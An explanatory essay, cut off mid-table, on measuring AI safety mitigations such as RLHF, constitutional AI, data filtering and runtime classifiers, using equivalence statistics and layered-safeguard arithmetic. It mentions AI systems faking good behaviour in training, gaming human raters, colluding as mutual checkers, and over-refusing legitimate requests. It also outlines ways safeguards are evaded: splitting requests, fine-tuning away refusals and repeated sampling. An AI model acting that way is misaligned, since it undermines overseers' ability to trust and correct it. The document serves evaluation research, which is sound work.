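# Measuring whether AI safety mitigations work: RLHF, constitutional AI and filtering

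## The main mitigations and what it means for one to work

An AI safety mitigation is any technical measure meant to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn to continue text from enormous collections of writing and which companies then train further to act as assistants. A model that can explain how a vaccine works may, for much the same reason, be able to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers try to limit this risk by removing dangerous material from the training text, training the model to decline certain requests, and screening conversations as they happen. Mitigations meant to stop people from misusing a released system are also called safeguards.

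Companies usually run several of these mitigations at once, and how much harm any one of them prevents is poorly understood. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists the lack of reliable ways to assess how well safety training works as an open problem.

### From training text to conversation

Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic also released the same model with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the test report that a developer publishes with a new model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair covers each stage at which a mitigation can act.

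Anthropic began with a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. It cleaned and filtered this material using methods such as deduplication, which removes repeated copies, and classification, which automatically sorts documents by content. The model then learned from what was left, in a stage called pretraining. As a safety measure, training-data filtering is meant to keep dangerous documents out of the collection so that the model can't learn from them. The card's account of the training data gives no figure for how much dangerous material the filters removed.

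After pretraining, Anthropic post-trained the model, aiming for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in its "constitution", a written statement of how the model should act. Anthropic also engages crowdworkers, people who do piecework through outside platforms, to choose the best of several answers, a task the card calls preference selection. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for a related model, Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore uses both written principles and preferences to train its current models.

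The last stage happens while someone is using the system. For cybersecurity, all of Fable's traffic is screened by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). Whatever the probe flags as cyber-related goes to a separately trained language model, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over the flagged request. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numerical parameters set by training) as Fable, but Anthropic relaxes some of these screens for vetted people and organisations.

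"Filtering" can refer to two different operations. Training-data filtering changes what a model learns, while a runtime filter leaves the model unchanged and controls what passes between it and the user. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes the training text of its GPT-6 Astra model as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", it is referring to training-data filtering. Evidence that one kind of filter works is not evidence about the other.

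### How RLHF and constitutional AI work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns people's choices between answers into a training signal. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. Developers first collect feedback, typically by having the pretrained model write two replies to the same prompt and asking a rater which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. A standard way to do this, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches under the name of Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

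$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and if A scores two points higher, the rater picks A about 88% of the time. In the last step, the original model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the average of $r$ minus a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.

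Nothing in the RLHF procedure refers to harm. If raters reward only helpfulness, RLHF makes a model more willing to help with any request, including dangerous ones. It becomes a safety mitigation only when raters mark harmful answers down, and even then it optimises for their approval. Casper and colleagues point out that a model can gain reward by sounding right to a rater who can't tell whether it is right. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries, with no time limit, missed over half of the critical errors. A high reward score is therefore weak evidence that harm has gone down, so harm has to be measured separately.

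Constitutional AI keeps most of the RLHF procedure but uses a model instead of people to label which answers are less harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an invented app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it pointed to privacy and possible illegality. When told to rewrite the reply, it advised against breaking in. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing at random from 16 written principles, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers together with ordinary helpful ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts. The researchers asked another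 model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better fit a principle, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the label. They mixed these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a preference model (the same thing as a reward model) on the mixture. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

Constitutional AI still relies on people to supply the helpfulness labels and write the principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they picked in a fairly ad hoc way. In 2022, crowdworkers judged the constitutional model less harmful than its RLHF counterparts. Because the two methods are closely related, the comparison was between two sources of labels within one kind of training.

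*Constitutional classifiers* are runtime filters, distinct from constitutional AI despite the similar name. Anthropic writes rules about what is permitted and forbidden, uses them to generate synthetic examples of both, and trains a separate classifier on the examples. The cyber screens on Fable 5.1 follow this design. Anthropic can switch off such a classifier for a vetted customer, but it can't do this with constitutional AI, because that training has already altered the model's weights.

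### Limiting, shaping, detecting

The Frontier Model Forum's report has a grouping that keeps these things apart. Training-data filtering falls under *capability limitation*, which tries to keep the model from having dangerous knowledge at all. RLHF and constitutional AI are forms of *behavioural alignment*: the knowledge stays, and training shapes what the model does with it. Probes and classifiers belong to *detection and intervention*. (The report has two further groups, for controls on who gets access and for help to outside defenders.)

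The grouping is useful mainly because the groups fail in different ways. If filtering has kept knowledge out of a model, an attacker can supply it in the prompt or through further training, and the Forum also warns that a model may piece a dangerous capability together from harmless sources. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since the biology that helps someone modify a pathogen often helps someone else design a vaccine. Trained refusals can fail when a user rephrases a request or splits it into steps, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model can sometimes undo the training altogether with a few dozen harmful examples. Runtime classifiers don't depend on the model behaving well, but some miss a harmful project when its author splits it into innocent-looking pieces or spreads it across several accounts. They also protect only the service they run on, so anyone who has downloaded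 a model's weights can run it without them.

A single ranking of mitigations from weak to strong would ignore how their effectiveness depends on what an attacker has. For example, data filtering might be the best mitigation against someone who has downloaded the model, but the worst against someone who can paste a good textbook into the prompt.

### Effectiveness is a difference

A mitigation works if there is less harm with it than there would have been without it. Its effectiveness is therefore a difference between two rates, for a stated attacker $a$ and a stated use $u$:

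$$\text{effect}(a,u) = H_{\text{baseline}}(a,u) - H_{\text{mitigated}}(a,u)$$

Here $H$ is the share of cases that end in harm, and the baseline is the same system without the mitigation. The Frontier Model Forum mentions early attempts by developers and outside researchers to model risk in this way, against an "unmitigated baseline".

Suppose a company reports that its model gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 2%. If the model gave 400 harmful answers without the mitigation, the mitigation prevented 380 of them, or 95%. If it also gave 20 without the mitigation, the mitigation made no difference, and the model was already cautious or lacked the knowledge to give harmful answers. If it gave only 10 without the mitigation, the mitigation made things worse. The reported 2% is the same in all three cases, so outsiders can't tell whether the mitigation worked unless the company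 also publishes the baseline.

A definition of a working mitigation has to specify the attacker, because persistence raises the chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). The definition also has to specify how the model is used, because a refusal rate measured in a chat window doesn't carry over to the same model working as an agent with tools and the ability to run code.

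Choosing the baseline takes care, as Fable 5.1 shows. The natural baseline for its runtime filters is the same weights with the filters off, which is Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox 147 browser, in a test set-up without the browser's own sandbox. Fable's classifiers fired on every cyber capability evaluation that Anthropic tried, so the requests fell back to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. The filters' effect is therefore the gap between Mythos 5.1 and an older but still capable model, which is smaller than the gap between Mythos 5.1 and no model at all. These tests measure the effect on users who don't try to disguise what they're doing. For those who do, Anthropic describes defeating the safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

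Mythos 5.1 would be the wrong baseline for Fable's *training*, though. Although the card describes Mythos in one place as having "no safeguards" and in another as having "more permissive" ones, it has been through safety training and still refuses some malicious requests. The right baseline is what Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" version, without the harmlessness training. But in the 2022 work, Bai and colleagues found that their helpful-only model became more harmful as RLHF went on, so a developer who measures from a helpful-only model will report a larger benefit than one who measures from the raw pretrained model. For training-data filtering, the clean baseline is a second model pretrained on the unfiltered text, which means paying for pretraining twice.

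The measured effect of a mitigation also depends on which others are in use. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and offline detection of abuse, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* also lists sandboxing during research and close monitoring of models in internal use. If safety training alone stops 95 of 100 harmful requests and a classifier catches 4 of the remaining 5, the classifier raises the share stopped by 4 percentage points. If the model had no safety training and the classifier still caught four-fifths of harmful requests, it would raise the share by 80 points. This is a good reason to test controls both individually and together, as the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers do.

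### Attack success and over-refusal

Harm is usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests, under a stated attack, that get a harmful answer. This is a convenient stand-in for $H$, but it falls short because a harmful answer is not yet harm to anyone. It also describes only the system that the tester attacked, so calculating the difference requires a second run on the baseline.

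An attack success rate of zero is easy to get. Bai and colleagues observe that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. Their own earlier models had moved in that direction because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. Evaluations therefore also need to measure the rate of *over-refusal*, which is how often the system refuses or blocks a legitimate request.

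Models that refuse more malicious requests often refuse more legitimate ones too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that on cyber-related coding tests the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models tested, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest. Anthropic ran those Opus 5.5 agent tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so the results describe the trained model and don't show how the product behaves. Someone who saw only the refusals of malicious requests would call Sonnet 5 an improvement and Opus 5.5 a step back, but I doubt that a security engineer who needs help patching software would agree.

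What counts as over-refusal also depends on the developer's policy. Fable 5.1 blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders, and Anthropic accepts that some of the people it turns away have innocent reasons. For those people the block is an over-refusal, but Anthropic doesn't count it as a false positive, because its count covers only uses that the classifier was never supposed to block.

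Two companies could therefore report identical attack success rates and over-refusal rates while disagreeing about what is harmful, what is legitimate, who is attacking and what the system would have done without the mitigation. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing is still done inside the companies that build the models. There is still no common measure of what mitigations achieve. The open questions are why none exists, what it would have to contain, and whether any test could show that methods as different as data filtering and a runtime classifier are equivalent.

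## When two different mitigations count as equivalent

Someone who calls a data filter and a runtime classifier "equally safe" could mean at least four things:

- *Same average*: both systems give harmful answers to the same share of the requests on a test.
- *Same failures*: both systems give harmful answers to the same requests.
- *Same resistance*: an attacker with a given amount of skill, time and access succeeds equally often against both.
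- *Same harm*: once the systems are in use, people suffer equally often and equally badly because of them.

Two systems with the same failures on a test must also have the same average on it. This is the only case in which one of these claims guarantees another. The average is by far the easiest to measure.

### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to two systems, once each, and both give 20 harmful answers. In system A, every request has a 2% chance of getting through on each try. In system B, 20 of the requests always get through and the other 980 never do, perhaps because its classifier misses one subject. If an attacker repeats every request 50 times, system A eventually answers about 640 of them, while system B still answers only 20. System B is much safer against most attackers, but it offers no protection against someone who wants an answer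 to one of those 20 requests.

Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that how much the chance of failure varies across requests determines how fast risk grows with repeated attempts, so a single-attempt rate isn't enough to show that two mitigations are equivalent.

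There is also direct evidence that models with similar averages fail on different requests. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave the same 6,000 prompts, about half of them labelled malicious, to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. On average, the Llama models gave harmful responses 2.13% of the time and the Qwen models 2.35%. But of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, 159 drew one from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. All three Gemma models, and no others, failed on 43 prompts, as one would expect if models from one developer share training data and methods.

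These models differ in much more than their mitigations, and some of the disagreement is probably chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that across four models, 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts got highly unstable decisions when the random seed and degree of randomness changed. A fair test of whether A and B have the same failures would therefore run each system twice and check whether A disagrees with B more than with itself.

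The rate of harmful answers is an even weaker guide to actual harm. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one kind of attack on three models in several ways. It succeeded 96.0% of the time if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time if another model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. On one model, many of the "successes" only translated the request back into English. Two systems that both fail on 2% of requests could therefore differ greatly in the harmful information they provide.

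Two mitigations could also differ in who gets hurt. In an audit of 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the models strongly suppressed harmful text about racial and religious groups but protected much less against attacks on disabled people. A system with the opposite pattern could have the same overall score.

### How medical trials test for sameness

In an ordinary drug trial, researchers hope to show that a new treatment beats an old one or a placebo. They start by assuming there is no difference, and reject that assumption if it would make their results very unlikely. If they can't reject it, they haven't shown that the treatments are the same. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives two common reasons for this outcome: the trial was too small, or it lacked "assay sensitivity", meaning it couldn't have detected a real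 difference. A safety benchmark lacks assay sensitivity if its requests are so easy that the model would refuse them without any mitigation, because even a mitigation that does nothing then gets the same perfect score as the others.

Unlike an ordinary comparative trial, an equivalence trial assumes that two treatments differ meaningfully until the data show otherwise. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to these trials, explains that no finite trial can show that two treatments are exactly equal, so researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference at which they would still call the treatments equally good. They claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions. Drug makers use such trials to show that a generic drug matches the original.

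A non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than the margin, and places no limit on how much better it can be. Researchers use this design when the new treatment has some other advantage. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* describes the case of a simpler surgical procedure that researchers expect to work about as well as the standard one. A developer who wants to replace a classifier with a probe that uses less compute is in the same position.

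Here is how this works for two mitigations. System A gives 10 harmful answers to 500 prompts (2%) and system B gives 15 to another 500 (3%). The difference is 1 percentage point, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.0099$$

or about 1 point. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.9 to +2.9 points. Because the interval contains zero, the test hasn't shown that A is safer than B. But B could also be nearly 3 points worse, so with a margin of 1 point the test hasn't shown equivalence either. The usual equivalence procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin, which amounts to using a 90% interval. That interval is a little narrower, from −0.6 to +2.6 points, and still fails.

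The same data do support the one-sided claim that A is non-inferior to B within 1 point, because A is at most about 0.9 points worse. A company selling A could truthfully say that its system is at most a point worse than B, but the company selling B could not make the equivalent claim about its own system.

With a very large test, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a margin of 2 points before testing six models on safety benchmarks, with and without the extra software that turns a model into an agent. Two of the three set-ups lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points, a difference that was statistically significant but still counted as equivalent within the 2-point margin. The third set-up, which divides a task among several calls to the model, lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, but its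 effect varied widely between models. On the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. An equivalence claim therefore has to specify which models and requests it covers.

### Choosing a margin and a sample size

Anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the results can nearly always claim equivalence. With a margin of 3 points, A and B in the example above count as equivalent, even though B might fail more than twice as often as A. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, therefore tells researchers to declare the margin before they run the test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that the data support, so that readers can judge whether it is small enough. For A and B, that margin would be about 2.6 points.

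Medicine also limits the size of the margin. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, it should be smaller than the smallest plausible benefit of the standard treatment over a placebo. Otherwise a placebo could pass as equivalent. The FDA, the American drug regulator, goes further in its 2016 guidance. As *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* summarises it, the new treatment should typically keep at least half of that benefit.

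For an AI mitigation, the placebo is the model without the mitigation. If a model fails on 3% of requests without safety training and 2.5% with it, a margin of 1 percentage point is twice the whole benefit, and in a large enough test the untrained model would count as equivalent to the trained one. A company that hasn't measured the failure rate without the mitigation can't tell whether its margin is too wide in this way. The half-the-benefit rule is far too generous when the benefit is large. If safety training cuts failures from 40% to 2%, a replacement that kept half the benefit would fail on 21% of requests, and no one would call that equivalent. The rule sets only an upper limit on the margin, and someone still has to decide, on non-statistical grounds, how much extra harm is acceptable within that limit.

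A strict margin needs a large test. If both systems really fail at the same rate $p$ and the margin is $m$, the number of independent prompts for each system is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each one-sided test. The 1.282 comes from requiring an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when it is true, with the remaining 20% split between the two tests. With $p = 0.025$ and $m = 0.01$, each system needs about 4,200 prompts, more than eight times the 500 in the example. Halving the margin quadruples that number. If the failures that matter happen once in 10,000 requests, and the margin is half that rate, each system needs about 685,000 prompts. The prompts also have to be independent, so 4,200 rewordings of 50 requests would not meet the requirement.

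Giving both systems the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies equivalence tests to models that developers have shrunk to cut running costs, and replaces $2p(1-p)$ with the share of items on which the two models disagree. (It also uses 0.84 in place of 1.282, which would give about 3,000 prompts in the example above, but then both one-sided tests pass together only about 60% of the time.) Suppose two systems each fail on 2.5% of prompts. If they fail together on 1.5%, they disagree on 2%, and about 1,700 shared prompts are enough. If they never fail together, they disagree on 5%, and the number goes back up to about 4,300. Sharing prompts therefore helps least when the mitigations fail on different prompts, as a data filter and a classifier may well do.

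Researchers rarely do any of this. Singh checked 16 published claims that a shrunken model was as good as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also found 145 cases in which the shrunken model had exactly the same benchmark score as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different items right. Those benchmarks mostly measure ability, not safety, but the average score on a safety benchmark can also stay the same when gains on some items cancel losses on others.

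### Which failures alignment methods share

Counting failures on a fixed set of prompts can show where two mitigations fail today. It says less about what would make both of them fail together in future. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai take up that question in theory. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Two of them are RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the method behind constitutional AI. The other five are:

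- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model;
- debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker models can do, and the results train a stronger model;
- representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty;
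- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.

For each technique, they consider seven conditions that might defeat it. One is that developers may be unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the cost or loss of performance that a technique brings. Another is that AI systems meant to check each other may collude. They argue that neither problem applies to RLHF, because companies already want it for commercial reasons and people supply the feedback. The safety tax isn't a problem for constitutional AI either, but one model judges another's answers, so the two might collude.

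The remaining five conditions threaten both RLHF and constitutional AI. The first is a very large or sudden jump in ability, because human raters can't judge work far beyond their own skill, and no one has shown that AI feedback works when the judge is much weaker than the model in training. Both methods could also fail if a model learns early on to fake good behaviour during training. Both may leave a model open to emergent misalignment, where further training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave across many other tasks. Both also rely on answers being easier to check than to produce, and on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

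Dung and Mai conclude that RLHF, constitutional AI and weak-to-strong generalisation, all in current use, share almost all their failure modes. They think Scientist AI would avoid four of the five shared failure modes, but would probably be much less capable. If they are right, adding constitutional AI to RLHF gives less extra protection than one would expect from a second method.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory and uncertain. They mark each technique as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear under each condition, without estimating how likely the conditions are. Sharing five of the seven conditions is therefore not a correlation and can't be used to calculate risk. Some of the marks rest on analogy. For example, they infer that constitutional AI is vulnerable to emergent misalignment because it trains a model in much the same way as RLHF, and the original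 experiments on emergent misalignment used models whose training methods are not public. They also left out monitoring and training-data filtering, so the study doesn't cover the pair of mitigations that look most different from each other.

### The arithmetic of layers

Overlapping failures matter most when a developer uses several mitigations together, as Casper and colleagues recommend. Suppose two layers miss harmful requests at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which both miss the same request:

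$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two layers each miss 10% and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. At a correlation of 0.5 they miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09$, or 5.5%. If they always fail together they miss 10%, so the second layer adds nothing. The gap between independent and fully correlated failures grows quickly with more layers. Dung and Mai calculate that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time have a joint failure rate of one in ten billion if they are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

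Correlated misses can reverse the choice between two mitigations, so a mitigation's value depends on what a developer combines it with. Suppose a developer already has a layer that misses 10% and is choosing a second. One candidate also misses 10%, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the existing layer's. The other misses 20%, independently of the existing layer. The candidate that misses 10% brings the joint miss rate down to 5.5%, while the one that misses 20% brings it down to 2%.

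Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found this pattern in gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A fixed list of text patterns missed 13.4% on its own but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the list alone missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but it caught no more of the actions that a stack of three judges had let through.

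Yang's actions came from a fixed collection, and nobody was trying to get past the gates. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them, so the 1.3% does not estimate how secure the gates are against an attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, older models, using attackers who knew the defences. They point out that the formula applies only when both layers face the same input. If a tester designs a separate attack for each layer, the tester learns which harmful topics can get past each one, but not whether any single prompt gets past both. Neither measurement predicts how an attacker would fare against the combined stack, where one layer may change what the next receives. In their tests, estimates based on testing each layer separately were too optimistic wherever the data were good enough to tell. In one measurement, the stack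 wrongly refused 83% of legitimate requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

The strength of a layer also varied with the attack. One classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but another attack with a thirtieth of the search budget had a 19% success rate against it. So even a correctly measured joint rate applies only to the stack, model and attacker tested.

### Whether the mechanism should count

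If two mitigations let through the same harm, it arguably doesn't matter how they work. A rule that favoured some mechanisms would penalise a better method merely because it was unfamiliar. Safeguards that work differently may also fail together, because some requests are hard for all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards, and the two runs succeeded on much the same topics, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation detectably above that. The overlap between safeguards could therefore come from the topics rather than from anything the safeguards share, and examining how they work wouldn't have revealed this.

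Outcomes alone are not enough to judge whether two mitigations are equivalent, because testers see outcomes only under the conditions they try. Nguyen and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, and their stricter evaluator found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, unchanged, the evaluator found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. They describe this as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion". A model that had never learned the material would have little to reveal even on the hundredth try, but both kinds of model could score perfectly on the first. Models can also refuse equally often while working differently inside, and companies with different safeguards can score alike on one set of attacks. Knowing the mechanism helps to predict whether the scores will still match when the conditions change.

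Every such prediction is about an outcome, so testers should measure it where they can, by repeating the request, retraining the model or switching off the classifier. A measured result should then outweigh any theory of how the mitigation works. But some of the conditions that Dung and Mai worry about, such as a sudden jump in ability, can't be produced on demand. In those cases testers can only reason about mechanisms, however tentative that reasoning is.

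When testers can produce the relevant conditions, knowing how a mitigation works is most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a developer replaces refusal training with a data filter and finds that the two score alike in ordinary chat. The developer should next test the filtered model with the missing knowledge pasted into the prompt, and the refusal-trained model after fine-tuning on harmful examples, because these are the known weak points of the two methods.

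## Experiments that compare training methods on the same model

Two released models differ in their training text, size, age and developer as well as in their mitigations, so a gap between their refusal rates doesn't show which mitigation is better. A controlled experiment removes most of the other differences. Researchers take one model, make several copies, train each copy by a different method and give all of them the same test. Suppose the untrained model answers harmful requests at a rate $H_0$, and the copies trained by methods A and B do so at rates $H_A$ and $H_B$. The difference between the effects of the two methods is then

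$$(H_0 - H_A) - (H_0 - H_B) = H_B - H_A$$

The starting rate cancels out because both copies share it. Two different starting models have two different starting rates, which don't cancel.

Researchers also need to match the amount of data and compute each method uses. If method A trains on twice as many examples as method B, A's better result may only show that more data helps. A perfect match is rarely possible because the methods require different material. Imitation requires one good answer to each prompt, preference training requires a better and a worse answer, and training on written principles requires a model to apply them. Researchers can use the same prompts for every method, but they then have to choose what else to let vary.

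### Constitutional AI against RLHF in 2022

Bai and colleagues published the best-known early comparison in December 2022. They trained models with 52 billion parameters by RLHF on helpfulness alone, by RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and by constitutional AI. Crowdworkers compared the models in open-ended conversation, and Bai and colleagues converted the workers' choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so a 100-point lead means that raters prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

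"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" plots ratings of each model's harmlessness against ratings of its helpfulness at several points in training. In the models trained on human feedback, gains in one came with some loss of the other. The constitutional models were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness.

However, the comparison tested more than the difference between human and machine labels. The crowdworkers who judged the finished models had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The test therefore penalised evasiveness, which earlier crowdworkers had rewarded and constitutional AI was designed to remove. A fairer comparison would have used an RLHF model trained on new human labels collected under the same instruction.

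The result is now mainly of historical interest. Elo ratings rank models but don't measure attack success rates, so the higher-rated model could still answer many harmful requests. The models only held conversations and had no tools. Anthropic now uses both principles and preferences, so neither of the models compared in 2022 resembles a current product.

### Written principles against preference pairs

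In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison and did measure attack success. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with most of its refusals removed, and trained every copy on the same 1,600 harmful prompts.

The preference arm used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from Meta's safety-trained Llama and the rejected ones from the uncensored model. No person labelled the answers, so this arm only loosely resembles RLHF.

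For the other arm, language models expanded three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions about an answer. A judge model answered the questions, and the results gave each principle a score between −1 and 1. The reward for an answer was

$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −1 for harmlessness gets a reward of −1, even though its average score is about 0.33, so helpfulness can't offset harm. The model also learned from 500 extra examples to draft, criticise and revise its answers. Training rewarded both the draft and the revision, with a bonus when the revision was better.

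The table gives attack success and false refusal rates as percentages. AdvBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests. In the "model-written" attack, another language model writes the prompts. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts through repeated variation and selection.

| Training | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | Model-written | AutoDAN | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.2 | 78.3 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 5.0 |
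| DPO, 100 updates | 82.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 93.0 | 4.8 |
| DPO, 800 updates | 56.2 | 25.8 | 9.9 | 80.3 | 6.5 |
| QA-LIGN, 100 updates | 34.5 | 26.9 | 34.0 | 52.6 | 0.7 |

After 100 updates, QA-LIGN was far ahead of DPO. With eight times as many updates, DPO roughly matched QA-LIGN on StrongREJECT and easily beat it on the model-written attack, but stayed well behind on AdvBench and AutoDAN. Dineen and colleagues also report averages over six collections of requests, 18.7% for QA-LIGN and 18.4% for the longer DPO run. These averages are inconsistent with the detailed results, in which QA-LIGN did better on five of the six collections, so the separate figures are safer to rely on. The attack prompts were prepared in advance against Meta's safety-trained Llama, and nobody adapted them to the newly trained models.

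The methods used different amounts of compute even for the same number of updates. QA-LIGN uses a judge model to answer 167 questions about each of five answers to each of 16 prompts, which by the paper's formula makes 13,360 judge calls per update, while DPO requires none. Even the longer DPO run may therefore have used less compute.

Unlike the DPO model, the QA-LIGN model also revised its drafts, and Dineen and colleagues scored only the revisions. They found that drafts could still be harmful after 100 updates. Learning to revise was not enough by itself, since a model trained only on the 500 examples still answered 80.6% of AdvBench requests. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of the principles from the benefit of a second attempt, because it had no DPO model that also revised its drafts.

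The false-refusal figures come from 200 harmless prompts, run three times. Even the starting model, which was designed to refuse very little, had a false-refusal rate of 5%, so some of what the automatic judge counted as refusal was probably unrelated to safety training.

### Three methods on three models

QA-LIGN's ranking might hold only for Llama. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this kind of dependence by applying three training methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, starting each time from the pretrained model. They used:

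- *imitation*, in which the model learns to copy good answers;
- *imitation with reasoning*, in which each answer to copy begins with an argument about whether the request is safe;
- *preference training*, using a method called ORPO that, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

The two attack tests used 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 from StrongREJECT, some direct and some wrapped in tricks such as role play or simple ciphers. The over-refusal test used 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. All results are percentages.

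| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pretrained only | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, imitation | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, preference | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, pretrained only | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, imitation | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
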